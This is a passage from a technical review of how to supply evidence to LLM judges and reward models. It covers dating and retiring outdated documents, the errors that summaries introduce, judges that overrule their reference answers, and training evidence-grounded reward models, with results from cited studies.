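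Another claim in the same dataset, that ivermectin is a treatment for COVID-19, needs the opposite approach. AVeriTeC's 2020 evidence was inconclusive, and trials in 2021 and 2022 found no meaningful benefit. The drug's effect did not change in those years, but researchers learned more about it, so the later trials are better evidence even for a claim made in 2020. A program that filters by date has to distinguish claims about a particular time from claims about lasting facts, because discarding everything published after a claim about a lasting fact can lose the best evidence.

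### Ranking newer pages higher

The simplest remedy is to add recency to the search ranking. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, each question had one current and two outdated documents, and the program scored every document as

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × notice

Similarity measures how well the document matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Notice is 1 if the document contains explicit language about one thing replacing another.

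With correct dates, the program reduced poisoning, the harm from outdated documents, by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but the rate remained between 53% and 61%. Without dates, the changes were small and could be due to chance. With wrong dates, the program never ranked the current document first, which was worse than ignoring dates. Wrong dates are a practical concern on the web, where a site may show the date of its last redesign or put today's date on every page.

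The *Chevron* example shows a weakness in the formula. In a collection that runs from 1984 to 2024, a guide from 2020 has a recency of 0.9 and the *Loper Bright* opinion has 1, a difference worth only 0.05 points. The opinion's notice adds 0.1 points, for a lead of 0.15, but the guide still ranks higher if its similarity to the question is more than 0.3 greater. Recency also makes the ranking worse when the user asks about the law as it stood in 2019.

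### Stating when the evidence applied

The large models used an explicit end date well, so it makes sense to label each piece of evidence with its period of validity. For the 2020 guide, the label could read "describes a rule in force from 1984 to June 2024". A program can also drop evidence whose period does not include the date of the question, so that the result does not depend on the judge noticing the mismatch.

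The end date is hard to find because the 2020 guide predates the rule change, so the program has to find a later document that announces it. Searching for whether the rule is still in force is more likely to turn up such a document than searching for the rule itself.

An existing record of changes saves this work, but it will have gaps, and machine-made records also contain false entries. In a separate case study on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, Shah and colleagues used a record that an AI system had extracted from the regulations. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 34 entries and found that five were not changes.

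Their experiment on internet standards suggests a cautious way to use an incomplete record, which is to give the judge a line from it only when it lists a replacement. Otherwise, the judge gets only the documents. It should then catch the remaining faults about as often as it did without a record, and would no longer assume a document is current because no replacement is listed. However, false alarms on amended documents would also stay as high as they were without a record. Nobody has tested this combination.

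### Removing facts that newer ones replace

Another approach is to remove old facts from the collection before the search. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, describes MemStrata, a product of his own company that does this for AI agents. It works in three steps:

1. **Store each fact in parts.** "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds" becomes a subject, a relation and a value.
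2. **Compare it with the stored facts.** If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, such as 3600 seconds, the program treats it as a replacement.
3. **Close the old entry.** The program gives the old fact an end date and leaves it out of ordinary searches, but keeps it in the database.

This rule does not depend on how similar two sentences look, which matters because a similarity score can't distinguish a correction from a restatement. In a small test, the average similarity between a fact and a contradiction of it was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for a fact and a restatement, on a scale where 1 means identical. Contradictions can score this high because changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does.

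Yadav tested MemStrata on changes to software names, settings, versions and interfaces. When a 7-billion-parameter model answered from an ordinary search, it gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases. With MemStrata, the figure was 0% to 3%.

These results come from the vendor and rest on four sets of 20 to 30 simple, templated facts. On less tidy sentences, the program's accuracy in handling replacements fell from about 97% to 44%. The tests also used the order in which facts arrived in place of their dates. If a web search loaded the 2024 opinion first and the 2020 guide second, a program following this rule would mark the current law as outdated and keep the old law. A judge's evidence store should therefore use the dates when changes took effect.

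Two sources may disagree even when both are dated correctly. A blog post from 2026 does not replace a medical guideline from 2024, so the program should treat a document as replaced only if the newer one comes from the same body or from one with the power to overrule that body. Many rules are also too complicated to represent with a single value. An amendment may change one clause and leave the rest in force, as with the internet standards that the judges wrongly flagged.

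### Expiry dates for stored evidence

Developers who store evidence to save on searches, for instance for a long training run, can give each item an expiry date after which the program must search again. There seems to be no published test of this with judges, but a simple calculation gives a starting point. If facts of a certain kind change at random, r times a year on average, the chance that a stored fact has changed after t years is

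P(changed) = 1 − exp(−r × t)

For advice that changes once every four years on average, r is 0.25, and the chance of a change reaches 5% after about two and a half months. A price may need to expire after a day, while the year a court decided a case needs no expiry date.

An expiry date limits how long stale evidence can remain in use, but it cannot prevent the error. *Chevron* stood for 40 years. If similar rules lasted that long on average, the same 5% limit would allow about two years between searches. On that schedule, a developer who stored the 2020 guide in May 2024 would have had a correct page for about a month and a wrong one for nearly two years. For subjects where a single decision can change many answers, it is safer to search regularly for new decisions and recheck the affected evidence as soon as one appears.

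## Condensing the evidence without changing what it says

Pages that pass the source and date checks are often still too long to give to a judge. A program can extract the relevant sentences, or a language model can summarise the pages. Either method can leave out something the judge needs. A summary can also change a page's meaning, which may lead the judge to the wrong verdict even when the page is correct.

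### Why shorten the evidence

The system in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) checks political claims against web pages. Its searches for a single claim returned about 45 readable pages of some 1,560 words each, or around 70,000 words in total. Current models can take in that much, but the developer pays for every word, and in reinforcement learning the judge may have to reread the evidence for each new answer.

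Irrelevant text can also distract the judge, although Kumar and colleagues found that even ten irrelevant documents did little harm when the right source was also included.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a much larger loss. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 claims from AVeriTeC three times with the same prompt. Its accuracy was 81.0% when it saw only the claim, 87.3% when it also saw the dataset's own evidence, and 38.1% when the evidence came from a simple word-matching search. On 55 climate claims, the same search lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 60.0%.

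The two results are compatible because Kumar's judge always had the right source somewhere in its prompt, while a word-matching search may never have found the right page. Condensing saves money and removes some clutter, but it can't add evidence that the search missed.

### Four forms of the same evidence

Suppose an answer claims that *Loper Bright* also overturned the earlier rulings that courts had made under *Chevron*. That is wrong, because the Supreme Court changed the method for future cases and left the earlier holdings in place. A program could give the judge the Court's opinion in any of four forms:

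| Form | What the judge would receive | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page | The whole document, over 100 pages with the separate opinions | It contains every qualification | It is expensive, and the judge has to find the passage |
| Excerpts | The sentences about earlier rulings, copied unchanged | A program can check them against the source | They may be unclear out of context, or the program may pick the wrong ones |
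| General summary | A paragraph that probably covers only the end of *Chevron* | Developers can reuse it for many claims | Its writer cannot know which details a later claim will need |
| Claim-focused summary | A line or two about the earlier rulings | It is short and can combine distant passages | The claim may influence the wording |

### How much of a source the judge needs

Kumar and colleagues used 166 answers from RAGTruth, 33 of them error-free, to test several ways of presenting a source. In one version, a program selected the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which came to 11% of the source. In another, it removed those sentences instead.

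| What the judge received | Real errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the sentences nearest to the claims | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| The source without those sentences | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many as with the full source |
| Numbered sentences, with a citation required for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| A graph linking claims to evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

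When the judge had only the nearest sentences, which made up 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors. It kept 94% when it had only the rest of the source, but as with a wrong source, it caught many real errors simply by flagging more. False alarms are therefore a better measure of the selection. They rose only slightly with the nearest sentences and nearly tripled with the rest.

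Numbering the sentences and requiring a citation cut false alarms by 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer, but also lowered the share of errors found by half a percentage point. A developer can make this change without shortening the source. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because each version ran only once and the drop amounts to about 16 fewer flags across 33 answers.

Selecting sentences did not help with every task. HaluEval's summaries of long documents were already difficult for the judge, which scored barely better with the document than without it. Giving it preselected evidence changed its balanced accuracy from 0.692 to 0.680, a difference within noise. A sentence in a summary may draw on several parts of a long document, which makes the right passages harder to select.

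On the same task, Kumar and colleagues had the judge restate the source before giving a verdict. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although an automatic check rated most of the restatements largely faithful. The judge could still see the source, so the drop suggests that a reasonably accurate paraphrase can draw a judge's attention away from the original. The test does not show what happens when a summary replaces the source.

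### Writing a summary for one claim

Chen and colleagues set out an early method for claim-focused summaries. They used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is now long outdated, but a developer could follow the same steps with a current one:

1. **Turn the claim into questions.** The model wrote ten yes-or-no questions about each claim, including questions about things it only implied.
2. **Search with each question.** The program kept ten pages per question and excluded fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim.
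3. **Select passages.** It cut the pages into overlapping pieces of 30 words and picked the ten most relevant to the claim. It then added 150 words of context on either side, merged passages that overlapped and kept the best four.
4. **Summarise each passage separately.** The prompt included the claim and four examples with summaries written by the researchers. For a passage that had no bearing on the claim, the model had to write that it was not relevant.
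5. **Reach a verdict.** A smaller model, trained on 800 fact-checked claims, read the claim with its summaries and chose one of six ratings from "true" to "pants on fire".

In a pilot, Chen and colleagues had the model write one summary of all the documents. The summary often included a verdict that the evidence refuted the claim, and these verdicts were less reliable than the trained model's. Summarizing each document separately makes such verdicts less likely and keeps each statement tied to one source. The researchers also tried telling the model not to judge a document's stance, but human raters preferred the summaries from the prompt with examples.

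Annotators found the summaries mostly faithful. The larger problem was that the retrieved evidence rarely covered every part of a claim. For example, a Wisconsin politician claimed that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States. The claim concerns the total number of deaths, but all four summaries gave rates relative to population. One ranked the United States 32nd for its rate of deaths from gun violence. Annotators marked all four summaries as faithful, yet none contained the totals needed to check the claim. The system rated the claim half true, while the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated it mostly false.

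### Summaries compared with excerpts

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared an LLM judge's verdicts when it reads a summary of the evidence with its verdicts when it reads excerpts of the same evidence. The closest experiments involve human readers or a different task.

In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) compared summaries with full web pages by having 200 people rate 120 political statements on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Half could open the full pages, and the other half got a list of points about each page, written by Llama 3 8B, which had been given the statement. Individual raters chose the correct rating 31% of the time in both groups, and those with summaries worked faster. Using the most common rating for each statement, accuracy was 42% with full pages and 38%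 with summaries, a difference that could be due to chance. Since most ratings were wrong in both groups, the experiment was not well suited to detecting subtle harm from the summaries.

*ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) compared summaries with unedited Wikipedia extracts by giving them to language models that had to decide whether a claim was checkable, an easier question than whether it is true. The system looks up the people, places and organisations in a claim and has a language model condense what it finds to about 150 words. The researchers tested two open models on two datasets, with three ways of preparing each model for the task, for a total of 12 comparisons.

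Compared with no context, unedited extracts changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 7.2 percentage points to a gain of 11.0. Replacing the extracts with GPT-4o's summaries improved accuracy in eight of the 12 comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and lowered it in four, by up to 1.7 points. The summaries helped mainly by recovering some of the accuracy that the extracts had lost.

Human readers rated the summaries less favorably. Three annotators scored summaries for 40 tweets about COVID-19 on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). GPT-4o's summaries averaged 2.93 for relevance, but only 1.80 for how clearly they indicated whether the claim was checkable and 1.62 for usefulness in deciding whether it was. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, scored almost the same. The annotators agreed only moderately, but the gap between relevance and usefulness is large. For the claim "Alaska made history this year",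 for example, the system's context consisted of facts about Alaska's geography, which are related to the claim but don't help a reader decide whether it can be checked.

Li and colleagues also gave their summaries to GPT-4o for ordinary fact-checking, on 6,666 claims from the FEVER dataset. Accuracy rose only from 88.7% to 89.3%, because GPT-4o accepted more false claims as well as more true ones. With a summary, it accepted 91.1% of the true claims, up from 85.9%. The published precision figures imply that it also accepted about 12.5% of the false claims, up from 8.5%. Background on the subject of a claim may make the claim look better supported than it is. The researchers did not run this test with unedited extracts, so it does not show whether summarising caused the rise in accepted false claims.

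Some evidence supports keeping the original wording. While building MemStrata, the memory system that retires outdated facts, Yadav found that the model that answers questions did worse on detailed facts when it received only the stored subject, relation and value. Giving it the original sentence restored its accuracy. Yadav reports no separate figure for this change. The finished system correctly answered 82% of 50 questions about a software project, compared with 62% for an earlier version that lacked the change and also merged similar facts to save space.

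Rewriting does help a search find sentences that make little sense out of context. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) describes a program that takes key sentences from PolitiFact articles and rewrites them to make sense alone. The rewritten sentences were easier to find than the originals, with a relative gain of up to 30% in a measure of how high the right result ranks. A developer can search the rewritten sentences but give the judge the originals, so that the judge still sees the source's wording.

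Excerpts are the safer default for a judge, mainly because a program can confirm that they match the source. Summaries are more useful when a verdict depends on passages scattered through a long document, or when the original is too technical or disorganised for the judge to follow.

### What goes wrong in a summary

The table gives an example of each common error. The summaries are invented, but some of the sources are real.

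| Error | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Lost date | A 2020 guide explains that federal courts must defer to agencies under *Chevron* | Federal courts must defer to agencies |
| Lost hedge | The drug may shorten the illness in some patients | The drug shortens the illness |
| Widened scope | *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* but left earlier holdings in place | *Loper Bright* overturned 40 years of rulings |
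| Merged sources | One page gives 11.8 gun deaths per 100,000 Americans in 2016, and a later page gives 3.96 deaths from gun violence | The US rate of gun deaths fell from 11.8 to 3.96 per 100,000 |
| Invented detail | The company will close its factory next year | The company will close its factory next year, with the loss of 400 jobs |
| Slant towards the claim | Deaths from foodborne illness rose after San Francisco banned plastic bags | The bag ban caused a spike in emergency-room visits, as the claim states |

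Only the higher of the two gun-death figures includes suicides. Each figure is accurate on its own page, and the false trend appears only when a model combines them.

A summary that drops a date or a hedge, or widens the scope, makes a stronger claim than its source. A judge that relies on such a summary will pass overconfident answers and may mark down careful ones as too timid, such as an answer stating that the drug "may help some patients" when the summary states that it works. If developers train on these scores, they teach the policy to drop its own hedges.

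An invented detail can happen to be true, because the model may have learned it in training. It is still an error in the evidence, because the judge will treat it as something a source reported.

The choice of excerpts can also slant the evidence. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) includes a prompt for extracting the smallest parts of a text that directly support a claim. If a judge's evidence came from this prompt alone, it would cover only one side. Because the prompt calls for very short excerpts, it could also cut off a date or an exception at the end of a sentence. A prompt that gathers evidence for a judge should call for passages that support or contradict the claim, along with any conditions attached to them.

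Recent measurements suggest that these errors persist in strong models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by people with summaries from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. The material included very long documents, scientific papers and European legal texts. Four automatic fact-checking programs, including SAFE and VeriScore, scored the human summaries 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. Human raters also found the human summaries more faithful and informative but considered those from GPT and Claude more coherent, so coherence is a poor sign of accuracy.

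These margins are not error rates. The automatic programs checked each statement against outside knowledge, so they would pass a true detail that the model added from memory, even though that detail would be an error in evidence meant for a judge.

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly measures omissions. The researchers tested AI agents that store summaries of long conversations and later answer questions from them. On the LoCoMo benchmark, four systems failed on 14.7% to 23.3% of questions because the summaries lacked the necessary information. On LongMemEval, which has longer histories, one system failed on 29.6% for the same reason. In the paper's example, a summary reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", so the agent can no longer tell whether a snack is safe.

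The systems wrote these summaries before receiving the questions, so the rates apply more to general summaries than to claim-focused ones. Claim-focused summaries should omit less, but no recent study seems to have measured how much less.

The difference matters for developers who prepare evidence before a training run, because the policy will write many answers to the same question, each with its own claims. A summary written for one answer's claims becomes a general summary when the judge uses it for the next answer, so it is better to store the source and condense it again for each new claim.

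### How the losses add up

Even modest losses at each step can leave the judge without good evidence for many claims. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the search finds the necessary evidence for 85% of claims, the summary preserves it 90% of the time, and the judge reads it correctly 92% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is

0.85 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.70

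Failures are probably not independent, since an obscure claim may be hard both to search for and to summarise. The result could range from 0.67, if no two failures ever affected the same claim, to 0.85, the rate of the weakest step, if the failures overlapped as much as possible. A developer can avoid assuming independence by measuring each step only on the claims that got through the previous one, then multiplying those rates to get the exact result.

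The result does not measure the judge's accuracy. On the other 30% of claims, the judge will sometimes be right from its own knowledge or by luck, but it can do worse than chance if the summary points firmly to the wrong verdict.

The same arithmetic shows when a summary is worth using. Leaving cost aside, it helps only if

share of evidence preserved × accuracy on the summary > accuracy on the full text

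With the illustrative numbers, the left side is 0.90 × 0.92, or about 0.83. If the judge would read the full text correctly more than 83% of the time, the summary lowers its accuracy, and only the savings can justify using it. Clutter like that in Kumar's test probably does less damage than losing a tenth of the evidence, so removing clutter is not a good enough reason to accept such a summary.

### Keeping a way back to the source

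The simplest safeguard is to keep the original words beside any summary, together with their date and publisher. For the *Loper Bright* opinion, the judge might receive this record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute |
| Quoted sentence | "*Chevron* is overruled." |
| Date | 28 June 2024 |
| Publisher | US Supreme Court |
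| Location | A link to the page in the stored opinion |

A program can check the quotation by searching for it in the source. The 2025 evidence-extraction prompt makes this possible by requiring every excerpt to match the original character for character, including any mistakes. An exact match proves only that the words appear in the source, so the record should also give access to the surrounding sentences.

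The next safeguard is to check whether the condensed evidence is enough to judge the claim. The record above confirms that *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* in 2024, but it can't settle the claim about earlier rulings because neither the summary nor the quotation mentions them.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a prompt that a developer could adapt for this check. The model first decides whether each passage establishes the whole claim or only part of it, then estimates what fraction of the claim's assertions the evidence addresses. The model may call the claim supported only if the evidence covers all of it. Incomplete coverage in a full source may mean that the claim has no support, but if the judge has only a summary, the program should return to the source before the judge reaches a verdict.

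The check can fail if the model fills gaps from memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) traces this problem to training in which the necessary evidence is always present. Its method trains the model on each claim with and without the key sentences, and penalises it for keeping the same verdict when they are removed. Developers could quickly test for the problem, without any training, by deleting the decisive sentence from each of a set of summaries and counting how often the model still reports that the evidence is sufficient.

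Zhu and colleagues built a complete system around returning to the source. TierMem, their memory for AI agents, stores conversations unchanged in pages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and links every summary to the pages it came from. It works as follows:

1. The program retrieves the summaries most relevant to the question.
2. A small model called a router decides whether they are sufficient.
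3. If they are, the agent answers from the summaries.
4. If not, the program opens the linked pages first and searches the rest of the store only if necessary.

To train the router, the researchers had the system answer each question once from summaries and once from the original pages. If only the answer from the original pages was good enough, they labelled the question as needing those pages. Developers of a judge could collect labels the same way, by taking claims with known answers and comparing the judge's verdicts from summaries with its verdicts from full sources.

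| Evidence used on LoCoMo | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% |
| Summaries, with the source when the router asks for it | 85.1% |
| Original pages every time | 87.3% |

The router opened the source for 39% of questions and recovered most of the accuracy that the summaries had lost. Zhu and colleagues report that it used 54% fewer input tokens than reading the original pages every time, but this excludes the router's own input tokens. With those included, the reduction is about 46%. On questions that the router sent to the source, accuracy was also higher with links (81.7%) than when the program had to search all the pages (77.5%).

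TierMem answers questions about past conversations, and nobody seems to have tested the same arrangement with a judge. A judge would probably share its main weakness, which is that the router identified only 71.7% of the questions that needed the source. This is partly because a summary may not show that something was left out. For example, a summary that mentions "dietary preferences" gives little hint of a peanut allergy. When a claim depends on an exact number, a date, a negation or an exception, a judge's program should therefore open the source even if the summary looks complete.

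## Getting the judge to decide by the evidence

A judge with the right passage in its prompt can still reach the wrong verdict. It may rely on what it learned in training instead of the passage, or mark a claim as false because the passage does not mention it. Developers can reduce both errors by choosing which verdicts to allow, what data to train the judge on and how to word the prompt.

### Three verdicts and the scores they produce

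Evidence supports a claim if it establishes the whole claim, assuming the evidence is accurate and still applies. It contradicts a claim if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise, it does not settle the claim. For example, the sentence "*Chevron* is overruled" supports the claim that the Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* and contradicts the claim that *Chevron* is still good law. It does not settle whether the justices were unanimous.

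Developers then have to turn these verdicts into a score. If an answer has s supported, c contradicted and u unsettled claims, a simple rule is

score = (s + w × u) / (s + c + u)

where w is the credit for an unsettled claim, from 0 to 1. A stricter rule gives zero to any answer with a contradicted claim and 1 to all others. The table applies these rules to a long answer with ten claims (six supported, one contradicted, three unsettled) and a short answer with four (two supported, two unsettled).

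| Rule | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share supported (w = 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Share not contradicted (w = 1) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Zero for any contradiction | 0 | 1 |

The first rule favours the long answer and the other two favour the short one, although the judge's findings are the same each time.

If w equals the chance that an unsettled claim is true, the score estimates the share of true claims in the answer. In the earlier example of a search that often missed true claims, about four in five of the claims without support were true, so w would be about 0.8 and the long answer would score about 0.84. But a high w also rewards padding. Adding five claims that nobody can check would raise the long answer's score from 0.90 to 0.93 with w = 1, but lower it from 0.60 to 0.40 with w = 0.

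The all-or-nothing rule, which some developers use as a training reward, is very sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a contradiction in 2% of correct claims, and its errors are independent. A fully correct answer with ten claims then has an 18% chance of scoring zero, and one with 50 claims has a 64% chance. For an audit, it is better to report the three counts separately and let the reader choose a rule.

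Grading short answers against a reference answer often involves a third verdict too, but it means that the answer is inadequate, not that the evidence is, as "not settled" does. In OpenAI's widely used SimpleQA prompt, the grades are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". If the reference answer is 120,000 citations for a paper, an answer of "around 100,000" counts as "not attempted" because it is too vague to confirm or contradict the reference.

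### Judges that overrule their reference

Grading against a short reference answer looks almost mechanical, since the judge only has to check whether the answer matches the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this when the reference conflicts with their own knowledge. They took questions from four datasets, created a false replacement for each reference answer, and prepared one answer to match each version. The judge graded both answers against both references, and the right verdict depended only on whether the answer matched the reference.

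The replacements came from two main sources. Random replacements were answers of the same type taken from other questions. For example, one changed the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. GPT-5 wrote the plausible replacements, which were false answers such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The table shows the accuracy of six of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions. Guessing would score 50%.

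| Judge | Random: original reference | Random: false reference | Plausible: original reference | Plausible: false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 84.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

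The judges failed in different ways. With random replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched the false reference. Qwen2.5 72B rejected about half of those answers, but it also passed 77% of the true answers, which it should have rejected because they didn't match the false reference.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in larger models. This is true within some model families, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B also did much better than the ordinary version, but reasoning did not fully solve the problem. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3 still lost 40 points on SciQ with random replacements.

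Three further tests suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes the failures:

- **Agreement with the judge.** Lee and colleagues selected questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. Accuracy was then almost the same with either reference.
- **Popularity.** When the replacement was a famous person, the judges lost more accuracy than when it was an obscure one. A judge can easily reject Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, because it knows a lot about him.
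- **Freshness.** Replacing the reference did the most harm on facts that never change and little on facts that change quickly, about which the judge's knowledge is presumably weaker.

The first test is less conclusive than it looks. The original reference also differed from the judge's answer on these questions, so if any difference were enough to cause failures, accuracy with that reference should have been lower. The judge may have had little confidence in its own answers, and some of the differences were slight, such as "separationism" versus "secularism" for the separation of church and state.

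Judges deferred to the reference most readily on fast-changing facts, which are also the facts for which a stored reference is most likely to be out of date.

Prompting helped only partly. Compared with the standard prompt, telling GPT-4o to grade only by the reference and ignore outside knowledge reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random replacements, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Asking it to reason before its verdict raised the loss to 66.2 with random replacements and lowered it to 17.8 with plausible ones. In one case, the reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and the enemy should be Shere Khan, so it marked the answer that matched the reference as incorrect.

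GPT-4o was factually right about Shere Khan. Its verdict was an error only because its task was to compare the answer with the reference. When a judge relies on its own knowledge over the reference, it does real damage if the reference is right and that knowledge is out of date. For example, a judge that still applies *Chevron* deference could mark answer A wrong even though its reference gives the current law.

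Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found a smaller sign of the same bias. On 50 free-text answers, they compared GPT-4o's grades with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human annotators, and 0.90 between the annotators. In one disagreement, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the accepted answer was yes. The answer under review agreed but repeated advice from its source to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o failed it because the advice was wrong and dangerous. That objection is sensible, but GPT-4o was only supposed to decide whether the answer matched the accepted one.

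### Why the same models follow outdated documents

These results seem to conflict with *Stale-Document Poisoning*, in which an outdated document often led models to abandon correct answers. The experiments differ in several respects:

| | False references | Outdated documents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Grade an answer | Answer a question |
| Text supplied | A bare answer, often absurd | A short document based on a dated official source |
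| Status of the text | False by design | Formerly correct |
| Instruction | Grade against the reference | None, or an instruction to follow the document |

The conflict partly disappears when the false references are plausible. The next table shows how often judges accepted false answers that matched the false reference, on questions from Natural Questions. The first five models were also used in the tests with outdated documents.

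| Judge | Accepted with a random reference | Accepted with a plausible reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74.9% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.3% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% |

Except for GPT-5, which followed almost any reference, these judges were much more willing to follow a false reference when it was plausible. An outdated medical guideline is even more plausible because it was once the official advice. So models that reject Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy may still follow the guideline without being inconsistent.

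Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of plausibility by giving models passages that agreed with their original answers, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it gave its original answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

Plausibility only partly explains which passages the models follow. When Sun and colleagues told the models to answer only from the passage, the models did not consistently follow plausible passages more than absurd ones. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage absurdly contradicted its prior knowledge than when the passage agreed with it, so it sometimes answered from that knowledge despite the instruction. The same model also used a passage that it was supposed to ignore.

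The experiments show that supplied text and a model's own knowledge can each override the other, and that instructions affect which one prevails but don't fully determine it. They also show that most of the judges above follow plausible false references more often than random ones. A full document may influence a judge more than a bare reference answer, and a model may defer less to supplied text when it grades than when it answers, but both ideas are conjecture. Researchers could test the first by giving one judge the same outdated rule as a reference answer and as a document, with the same instruction each time, which none of these studies did.

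The likely error depends on the judge. Older models without reasoning may overrule a correct reference, especially on familiar facts. GPT-5's results suggest that newer judges will more often follow the reference, even when it is wrong.

### Training a judge to use evidence

Most reward models learn from general preferences, which give them little practice in comparing an answer with a document. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, built training pairs to teach this skill. They started with questions from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with web passages, and proceeded as follows:

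1. **Prepare questions with and without enough evidence.** They linked the passages to full documents. If a passage needed for the answer had no matching document, they treated the question as unanswerable, even if related documents remained.
2. **Collect answers.** Several open models answered each question from its documents.
3. **Label the answers.** DeepSeek-V3 assessed whether each answer addressed the question, agreed with the documents and declined to answer when the evidence was insufficient.
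4. **Form pairs.** The preferred answer was relevant and supported. The rejected one was either irrelevant, or relevant but unsupported. For unanswerable questions, a refusal beat any attempt to answer.
5. **Balance the pairs.** They spread preferred and rejected answers across the models that wrote them, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising one model's style.

This produced 4,000 training pairs. Four reward models trained on them, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, scored from 70.0% to 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs in which the judge has to choose an answer based on a supplied text. The best earlier reward model of the same type, with 27 billion parameters and 80,000 general training pairs, scored 59.7%.

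The largest difference was on questions that the text could not answer. The earlier 27-billion-parameter model chose the refusal 23.2% of the time, compared with 66.4% to 82.8% for the new ones. When Coman and colleagues repeated the training without documents or the label for factual support, overall scores fell to between 52.3% and 56.9%, close to chance.

The models did worse on another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench. With its evidence, they scored 59.2% to 63.1%, below general reward models at 67.3% to 74.1%. Without the evidence, their scores rose to 63.3% to 69.2%. Coman and colleagues suspect that much of the benchmark's evidence is irrelevant or unhelpful. If so, the result shows that poor evidence can mislead a judge trained to rely on it. The team did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgments.

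Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Reward*, used more data and a broader definition of quality. They collected 35,000 training pairs from three tasks: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data and summarising BBC articles. For each prompt, they picked two of 12 models at random to write responses. OpenAI's o3-mini then compared the two responses, mainly on unsupported content and coverage, but also on length and, in the question-answering task, citations.

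Human annotators agreed with o3-mini's choices on 81% of 300 sampled pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on o3-mini's choices picked the preferred response 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the best of ten existing reward models. Since o3-mini also labelled the test pairs, part of this advantage may come from learning o3-mini's particular preferences.

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward model to choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt and trained two small policies on the chosen responses. For the policy based on Mistral 7B, human annotators preferred the trained version's responses to the original's in 66% of 150 comparisons. This result is better evidence that the scores were useful, although the sample is small.

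### Legal reward models that learn when to decline

An LLM judge assessing legal answers also has to recognise when the retrieved passages look relevant but do not contain the rule. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, created such cases from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They paired each question with six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the passage with the answer and nine distractors, and the other three contained only distractors.

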